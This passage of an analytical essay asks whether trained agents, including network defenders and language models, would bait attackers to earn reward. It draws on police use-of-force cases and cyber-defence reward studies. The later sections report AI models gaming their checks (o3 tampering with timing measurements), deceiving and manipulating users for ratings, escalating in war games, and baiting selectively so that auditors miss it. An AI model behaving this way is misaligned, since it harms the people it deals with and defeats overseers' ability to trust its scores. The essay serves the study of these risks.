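The Police Executive Research Forum's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection Use of Force Review* (2013) describes a possible case of this. The forum, which advises police forces, examined 67 files on the use of deadly force by US border officers and agents between January 2010 and October 2012. In 15 of them, agents had fired at vehicles. The forum suspected that in many of these cases the driver was trying to get away and the agents had deliberately stepped into the vehicle's path, "creating justification for the use of deadly force". Most of the drivers were non-violent suspects who posed no threat apart from the moving vehicle.

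The forum also suggested that some shots came from frustration, when agents on foot had no other way to stop someone who was driving off. Deadly force was permissible against an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A car driving toward an agent may pose that danger, but one driving away from him does not. An agent who already wanted to stop the driver could therefore gain permission to use deadly force by stepping in front of the car, just as the guard without a bonus gained from an attack when it could impound the attacker's van.

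The evidence is suggestive at best. The forum worked from files that were sometimes incomplete, and it was not asked to judge individual cases. An agent may step in front of a car expecting the driver to stop, with no thought of shooting. Some press accounts made the claim sound more certain. The Nation's *At Last, US Border Agency Releases Critical Report of Deadly Force Practices* presented as a finding that agents had stepped in front of vehicles to justify shooting, while The Christian Science Monitor's *Report shows 67 cases of excessive force by Border Patrol* kept the word "suspected".

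Agents who faced rock throwers may have invited danger more passively. The forum reviewed 25 cases on land and four on water, and found that some agents had stayed close to the rock throwers when they could reasonably have moved out of range. Their conduct resembles that of the guard that doesn't repair a broken lamp. It is even harder to judge than stepping in front of a car, because the agent only has to stay where he is.

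The forum proposed barring agents from firing at a moving vehicle unless someone is using deadly force against them or another person by some means other than the vehicle. Applying this rule does not require judging an agent's intent. An agent who steps into a car's path gains no permission to shoot and still risks being run over. An agent who ends up in the path through no fault of his own may not shoot either. The forum thought he would lose little by this, because a half-ounce bullet is unlikely to stop a 4,000-pound vehicle and disabling the driver leaves no one steering. It reported that similar policies had worked in several large US jurisdictions for over 40 years.

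In 2013, PBS reported that Michael Fisher, then chief of the Border Patrol, called the recommendations "very restrictive" and said agents could still use deadly force against people throwing rocks and drivers who posed a threat. Under more recent policy at the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the agency, officers should avoid "intentionally and unreasonably" putting themselves where deadly force is their only option, according to Good Morning America. Unlike the recommendations, this policy requires someone to judge what an officer intended and whether it was reasonable.

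That question arose again in January 2026, when an officer of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the same department, shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis. In *'That's a dangerous decision to make'* (Galofaro, 2026), policing experts said they were baffled that the officer had stepped in front of a moving vehicle. *Most police forces banned shooting at moving vehicles decades ago* (Jones, 2026) contrasted ICE's rules with those of other forces, and an article on Techdirt noted that ICE's policy didn't clearly instruct officers to get out of a vehicle's way where feasible. President Trump said Good had tried to run over the officer. The events are too disputed to serve as evidence that the officer was seeking permission to shoot.

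### Judging only the moment of threat

In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how far back a judge should look when assessing an officer's use of force. In 2016 a Texas officer, Roberto Felix, stopped Ashtian Barnes on a highway near Houston over unpaid tolls and told him to get out of the car. Barnes started the engine instead. As the car began to move, Felix jumped onto its doorsill, shouted at him to stop and fired two shots inside, killing him. Felix fired the first shot two seconds after stepping onto the sill.

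The lower courts applied a *moment-of-threat* rule, under which all that mattered was whether the officer was in danger when he fired. Felix was in danger because he was clinging to a moving car, so the courts ruled for him without considering how he came to be there. The same rule would let the guard use force in every state labeled "under attack", however it got there, which is the form of permission a baiting guard can exploit most easily.

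The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the rule. It held that courts must consider all the relevant circumstances, with no time limit, because earlier events affect how a reasonable officer would understand later ones. A judge may now consider what an officer did before the threat arose, but the Court expressly declined to decide whether, or how, an officer having created the danger himself counts against him. That question wasn't properly before the Court because the lower courts had never considered Felix's step onto the doorsill.

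The case went back to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that had ruled for Felix. Higginbotham (2025), in *Barnes v. Felix*, wrote for the panel that the shooting was still reasonable when the events leading up to it were considered. He reasoned that if Felix had stayed on the road, Barnes could have begun a dangerous chase in rush-hour traffic or injured him with the car, so stepping onto the sill was a defensible choice among bad ones. In 2024 the same judge, who already knew the main facts, had written separately that he would have found the shooting unreasonable if the law had let him consider everything that led up to it. Detecting an invited attack requires looking at what came before it, but this evidently doesn't make the verdict obvious.

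Other appeals courts have disagreed about danger that an officer creates, and a footnote in Higginbotham's opinion collects their positions. The Sixth Circuit has said that force may be excessive if the officer unreasonably put himself in danger, and the Tenth asks whether his "reckless or deliberate conduct" contributed to the need for force. The Ninth considers an officer's tactics but won't find a violation merely because bad tactics led to a deadly confrontation. In an older decision, the Fourth treated the officer's part in creating the danger as irrelevant. Alcaraz's formal test checks whether an agent had a safer option earlier. A court that asked the same about the officer would have to begin with his step onto the doorsill.

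A rule strict enough to deter officers from creating danger could also change how drivers behave. In a separate opinion that three other justices joined, Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued that more drivers would flee if officers were known to do nothing about it. Burglars could exploit Alcaraz's test similarly. Neither Felix's conduct nor the ruling shows that officers seek out danger so that they may use force. Felix had to react within seconds to something Barnes did, and nobody proved that he wanted a reason to shoot. In February 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Fomby and Fomby, 2026) asked the Supreme Court, on behalf of Barnes's mother, to take the case a second time.

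### How far people resemble a trained guard

People who invite attacks risk being hurt. An officer who steps in front of a car may die, and a player who draws fouls takes real blows. Damage to the guard's robot deters the guard only as much as the designer penalizes it in the reward. Reputation also restrains people, because referees may stop believing a known flopper, but it would not restrain a guard whose judge treats each night separately.

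Scruples probably hold some people back. The matches that David and colleagues studied averaged only about three dives each, although a third of dives worked and none were punished. But a player who falls also gives up the chance to play on, so scruples may not be the main reason dives were rare. A guard trained only on reward would have no such scruples unless it had acquired them elsewhere.

An agent in training can also try a bait far more often than any player, since each round of training may involve hundreds of games, as it did in Q*bert. But people need fewer tries, because Harden knew what a foul was worth and could work out how to draw one, and a footballer can learn to dive by watching others. The human cases may therefore overstate how easily a small agent that starts from random moves would find a bait.

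These cases are also a biased sample. Foul-drawing and staged crashes are well known because they worked, and nobody keeps a list of rules under which people could have profited from being attacked but didn't try. The football data are less biased in this way because the researchers counted every fall that looked like a tackle or a dive.

Unlike a referee or a court, a designer with a simulator can rerun the same night with the gate shut and see whether the intruder still attacks. No judge can find out what Barnes would have done if Felix had stayed on the road. But the comparison depends on how realistic the simulated intruder is, and a real one may respond to different temptations.

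## Whether the result carries over to network defenders and language models

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a network defender or a language model would bait attackers under a rule that permits or rewards defense, so the evidence on both is indirect. Researchers publish the rewards they give simulated network defenders, so readers can work out which rewards would leave a defender better off when attacked. Experiments on language models have tested cheating, manipulation and escalation, each of which covers part of what baiting requires.

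### Rewards that only charge for losses

A simulated defender usually protects a small network of computers against an attacker that follows a script. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which collects advice from a workshop of 25 experts, gives an example of a typical reward. The defender loses 2 points when the attacker compromises a computer and 1 point for restoring it, and gains 0.1 for making no intervention. An attack that it repairs at once leaves it about 3 points worse off than no attack, so the reward gives it no incentive to attract attacks.

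A widely used test, CAGE Challenge 2, works the same way. According to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), the defender loses 0.1 points at each step for every ordinary computer the attacker fully controls and 1 point for every server. There is no penalty for the one computer the attacker holds from the start, which the defender can't win back. The defender also loses points for restoring a machine, and the best possible total is zero. In *The MAL Simulator*, the defender loses points for the attacker's progress and for its own measures. The penalty for shutting down a computer equals the value of its availability, and the penalty for restricting its connections is half that. Even a perfect defense against an attack therefore scores worse than facing no attack.

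A positive reward doesn't have to create an incentive to bait. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) compared five rewards in the Yawning Titan simulator, on networks of 2 to 50 computers, with 25 training runs for each combination of settings.

| Reward at each step | Computers compromised, on average |
|---|---|
| +1 if none is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 |
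| +1 if none is compromised | 2.69 |
| −1 per compromised computer, plus charges for the defender's actions | 6.21 |
| −1 per compromised computer | 6.29 |
| −1 only if all are compromised | 10.29 |

The two best reward functions give the defender points for a clean network, and an attack can only take those points away. In this simulator, a designer doesn't have to choose between training an effective defender and avoiding a motive to bait. The result may depend on each run starting with a clean network, which lets the defender find the reward immediately. It was also less clear in a version of the CAGE network. When defenders were rewarded for a clean network, the attacker gained privileged access less often than under the standard reward but disrupted the most important server more often (0.28 times per run, compared with 0.03).

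Bates and colleagues also found that the reward in these simulators can miss an attack. The simulator calculates the reward at the end of each step, so if the attacker compromises a computer and the defender restores it within the same step, the defender still gets the full reward. The defender therefore has no reason to prevent such attacks. If a designer added half a point for each restoration, the defender would gain half a point from every such attack, and it could score well by leaving one computer easy to break into and repairing it again and again. None of the five rewards includes such a bonus, but a designer might add one to encourage quick repairs.

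### Rewards that pay for contact with attackers

Defenders that use deception are more likely to gain from an attack, because their designers want them to keep the attacker busy or learn from him. *Network Defense is Not a Game* (Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley, 2021) describes a defender trained on a ten-computer network in which an attacker tried to steal valuable data. The defender could isolate a computer or move it to another network, including a fake one. The reward favored trapping the attacker in the fake network over isolating him, and penalized the defender for moving or isolating computers that were behaving normally.

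With all three learning algorithms the researchers tried, the trained defenders let the attacker reach his goal. Some had learned to let him steal fake data. With the best settings, their average reward approached 1. Others let him take the real data most of the time. When the attacker mixed in activity that looked like an ordinary user's, the defender failed to learn a suitable policy, and the attacker usually got the real data.

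These defenders let attacks go ahead because that earned more reward than stopping them, but their designers intended this. The reward favored one response over another once an attack was already under way. It would give the defender a motive to attract attacks only if trapping an attacker earned more than a run with no attack.

The closest case to baiting is older. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Adaptive Honeypot Engagement through Reinforcement Learning of Semi-Markov Decision Processes*, modeled a network of 11 *honeypots*, decoy systems that imitate real ones but have no legitimate users. When an intruder is in the real network, the defender can eject him or lure him into the decoys by deliberately exposing weaknesses. She earns a reward for studying him there. If she nets $r$ points per hour and discounts later information at a rate $\gamma$, keeping him for $T$ hours is worth

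$$\frac{r}{\gamma}\left(1 - e^{-\gamma T}\right)$$

With $r = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, keeping an intruder for ten hours earns the defender 6.3 points, and keeping him for twenty earns 8.6. Later hours add less, but ejecting him ends the reward altogether. The defender therefore gains by keeping him if the risk of his getting back into the real network is small enough. The guard had the same motive to drive a burglar off instead of handing him to the police.

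Huang and Zhu calculated the best policy for an invented example. In the long run, that policy keeps the intruder among the decoys with a probability of 91 percent, and in the decoy database, the intruder's main target, with a probability of 41 percent. They also simulated a defender that used Q-learning, and its estimate of one action's value came close to the correct figure after about 400 steps. That is very fast, but the model has only 13 states, and the defender doesn't have to discover how to build a decoy. The intruder it lures has also already broken in. The example therefore shows that a reward for engagement can favor luring an intruder over ejecting them, but it doesn't show that a defender would tempt an outsider.

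*Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (2021) justifies such rewards on the grounds that the longer an attack lasts, the more the defender can learn about the attacker's tools and methods. Counting log entries is an easy way to measure this. *An Adaptive Multi-Layered Honeynet Architecture for Threat Behavior Analysis via Deep Learning* (Möller, 2025) describes a prototype, built with Germany's federal information security office, in which an agent decides when to move a visitor from a simple sensor to a realistic honeypot. The agent's reward grows with the number of log entries that follow. Möller points out that an unskilled attacker could inflate this reward by filling the logs with noise, while a skilled attacker who took a few important actions would add little to it.

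The agent's reward has the same weakness in the other direction. If the agent could also choose what the honeypot offers, it would maximize its reward by attracting noisy attackers, even if the defender learned nothing from them. A better measure of what the defender learns would reduce this problem, but the agent would still get more reward from an attack than from no attack. *Network and Device Level Cyber Deception for Contested Environments* (2026) adjusts the defender's reward by a score for the responses of a honeypot that runs on a language model. The agent learned to steer traffic toward the better decoys. A score like this rewards the quality of a lure rather than the number of people who fall for it, though the two may be hard to separate if convincing decoys hold attackers longer.

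### What happened when decoys paid

The experiment in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* allows a more direct comparison because the researchers varied the reward penalty for a decoy and observed the defender's behavior. Human experts wrote one set of rewards, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote two sets for a more "proactive" defender. The defender could place a decoy, remove one or do nothing. The last three columns of the table give the number of steps the attacker needed, in 95 percent of test runs, before first doing serious damage.

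| Rewards | Placing a decoy | Doing nothing | Ordinary attacker | Stealthy attacker | Aggressive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' | −20 | 0 | 15 | 13 | 10 |
| Proactive, first version | +20 | −5 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Proactive, second version | −5 | −5 | 11 | 18 | 15 |

With the first proactive version, the defender spent 35.1 percent of its actions placing decoys against the stealthy attacker and 39.5 percent against the aggressive one. With the second, the shares were 34.2 and 22.4 percent. Rewarding each decoy with 20 points thus produced a defender that placed many decoys but was never the best at delaying damage. Against the stealthy attacker, the second version placed almost as many and delayed damage longer, even though it lost 5 points for each decoy.

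The defender also earned a reward when the attacker hit a decoy and lost points when he hit a real computer. Suppose a hit is worth $v$ points either way and a share $d$ of hits land on decoys. The average hit is then worth

$$dv - (1-d)v = (2d - 1)v$$

which is positive once more than half of the hits land on decoys. The actual threshold was probably higher, because damage to real computers also brought lasting penalties. But a defender that can fill a network with decoys may be able to turn attacks from a loss into a gain without any change in the reward.

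A defender responding to this gain should have placed more decoys against the aggressive attacker, whose most damaging action was worth 150 points, than against the stealthy one, whose most damaging action was worth 15. The first proactive version placed slightly more against the aggressive attacker, but the second placed far fewer. The "aggressive" and "stealthy" labels also changed only the rewards, and the attacker's mix of actions hardly varied, so the defender had no chance to learn that decoys bring more attacks.

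### Nobody to tempt

Most of these simulators have the same limitation, so a defender trained in them can learn to redirect attackers but not to create them. In the tests by Bates and colleagues in Yawning Titan, the attacker attacked on 90 percent of steps and did nothing on the other 10 percent, whatever the defender did, so no reward could have made baiting worthwhile. Simulated ordinary users, where there are any, don't become attackers when they see an opportunity. In *The MAL Simulator*, they exist only as a rate of false alerts.

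This may change, because researchers have good reasons to want more realistic opponents. Hicks and colleagues advise against relying on fixed attackers, since defenders trained on them tend to fail when conditions shift. They recommend attackers that switch strategies, learn alongside the defender or run on language models. *The MAL Simulator* supports this advice, since its trained defenders did much worse against an attacker that had itself learned by reinforcement learning. But a defender can influence an attacker that adapts. If designers use such attackers and also reward the defender for each captured intruder, they will unintentionally create the conditions for baiting.

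None of these studies reports a defender that secretly let attackers in to earn a reward for removing them. This is weak evidence that it never happens, partly because of how researchers evaluate defenders. According to Hicks and colleagues, they typically report the average reward per run and how much it varies. A defender that admitted ten intruders and collected a bonus for removing each one would score very well. Hicks and colleagues recommend also recording how often attackers hit the computers, which computers they hit and how. A rise in both attacks and reward during training would be the obvious sign of baiting.

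### Decoys and enticement

Anyone who connects to an approved decoy server was probably already looking for something they shouldn't access. The decoy affects where they attack more than whether they attack, and its owner controls what they can reach. By contrast, an agent that left a real server unprotected to earn a bonus would risk property its owner wanted kept safe.

The difference can disappear if the agent chooses the lure and the reward counts only captures. Suppose 100 people can reach a company's network, and three of them mean to attack it. A decoy that draws two of the three away from the real servers has protected the company and caught two attackers. Now suppose the agent labels a decoy folder "salaries" and places it where every employee will see it. Five curious employees open it. The agent is rewarded for five more captures, although the company is no safer and the employees,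 who had planned no harm, are in trouble.

Möller lists entrapment among the legal and ethical questions for anyone running a honeypot. In American criminal law, a defendant can claim entrapment if the government induced him to commit a crime he was not already disposed to commit. The doctrine mostly doesn't cover private companies, but whether the person would have attacked without the lure is the right test for an automated defender too. A decoy on the open internet is easier to justify than the salaries folder, because most of what reaches it is automated traffic that tries many machines anyway. A designer who wanted to use the test in training would have to simulate people who might or might not attack, and deduct the captures that the lure produced.

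### Language models that exploit their scores

Language models already exploit badly written rewards, often in ways their training examples made likely. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one attempt, it was supposed to make a program run faster but instead tampered with how the test measured time. When METR asked o3 whether this was what the user wanted, the model answered no in all ten trials. On a larger, more varied set of tasks, it cheated in under 1 percent of attempts, so the rate depended heavily on the task.

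The problem has persisted in newer models. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026, it reported that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated.

Baiting requires more than this, because the agent has to act on another party instead of a test program. Still, the results weaken one reason to doubt that a capable model would bait, since a model that knows its user wouldn't approve may take the shortcut anyway.

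In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied how such habits spread. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training in which the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, including by sabotaging code for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misbehavior mostly disappeared.

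A model that learns to lure intruders on its owner's instructions may learn something fairly narrow about honeypots. If it learns to do so against instructions, it may also learn that rules don't matter when breaking them is rewarded. No one has tested this with lures, and the model's cheating in the original experiment had no human victim.

### Learning to influence people

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) gives direct evidence that training can teach a language model to manipulate people for reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users, which were themselves language models. The models learned to win good ratings by harmful means, for example by encouraging a user's destructive habits or claiming to have made a booking that had failed. When only 2 percent of the users were open to manipulation,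 the models learned to recognize those users and behaved normally with most of the others.

That selectiveness can make baiting worthwhile even when few people would respond. Suppose a bait raises the chance of attacking by 50 percentage points, but only for 2 percent of the people who pass the warehouse. If an attack is worth 6 points to the guard, baiting everyone gains $0.02 \times 0.5 \times 6 = 0.06$ points per person, far less than the 1 point the guard loses for each bait. If the guard baits only the people who would respond, each bait gains an average of 3 points before subtracting that point. A model that is good at reading people might therefore learn to bait even if most people ignore bait. Selective baiting would also be hard to find, because an auditor who sent ordinary visitors past the gate would see nothing wrong.

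Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad examples. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the manipulation became subtler.

El and Zou (2025) found a related effect in *Moloch's Bargain*, in which models competed for the approval of simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, training raised sales by 6.3 percent, and deceptive marketing rose by 14 percent even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In both studies, the people were simulated and the models were trained to win a good rating, a purchase or a vote. Getting someone to attack is harder because the attacker has to do something risky and hostile, but rewarding a model for the attack would reinforce the bait in the same way.

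### Provocation in war games

War games come closer to testing provocation, although nobody trained the models in them to win. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), five models played the leaders of imaginary countries. All five escalated at times, even in games that started without a conflict, and their moves often led to arms races.

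Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) in simulated nuclear crises. Each side announced its intentions before acting, so it could bluff. The models bluffed and reasoned at length about what their opponents believed. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and no model ever chose to give in or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a deadline but much more aggressive when it had to win by a certain turn.

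These models could therefore provoke an opponent and reason about how he would react, which are two of the abilities that baiting requires. But they didn't need to be attacked before using force, and a counterattack brought them no reward. If a model threatens its opponent to make him back down and he fights instead, the threat has failed, whereas a baiting model would make the threat in order to start the fight. To tell these apart, the researchers would have to run the same games with a rule that allowed force only in response to an attack, and see whether the models made more threats.

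The effect of the deadline also suggests that tests could miss provocation. A model that never provokes anyone during a long, quiet trial may still do so near the end of a period in which it has to earn a bonus.

### Knowledge of traps and respect for norms

A language model has been trained on descriptions of ambushes, stings and staged accidents, so it doesn't have to discover baiting by chance, as a small agent does. In this respect, the small-game experiments probably understate how easily a language model would come up with a bait.

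Models also learn from text that condemns entrapment, and developers train them to behave well. In the war games by Rivera and colleagues, the one model without this training, the base version of GPT-4, chose the most violent and unpredictable actions. But that is only one model, and it was also worse at following instructions. The models in Payne's games had much more of this training and still escalated, although they may have treated the crises as fiction.

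Human norms don't include a simple rule against bait, either. People approve of honeypots and some police stings, and they admire a general who feigns a retreat. A model could leave a real server exposed and call it a honeypot, which would sound reasonable to a supervisor who didn't know the server held real data. A list of decoys the owner has approved would be more useful than a general instruction not to entrap anyone.

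How much a language model's norms against baiting matter depends on the reward. A model that only loses points when someone attacks has no reason to violate them. A bonus for each intruder caught would keep rewarding baiting, and the experiments on cheating and manipulation suggest that the norms often won't withstand such training, at least when the reward is frequent and nobody penalizes the methods used to earn it.
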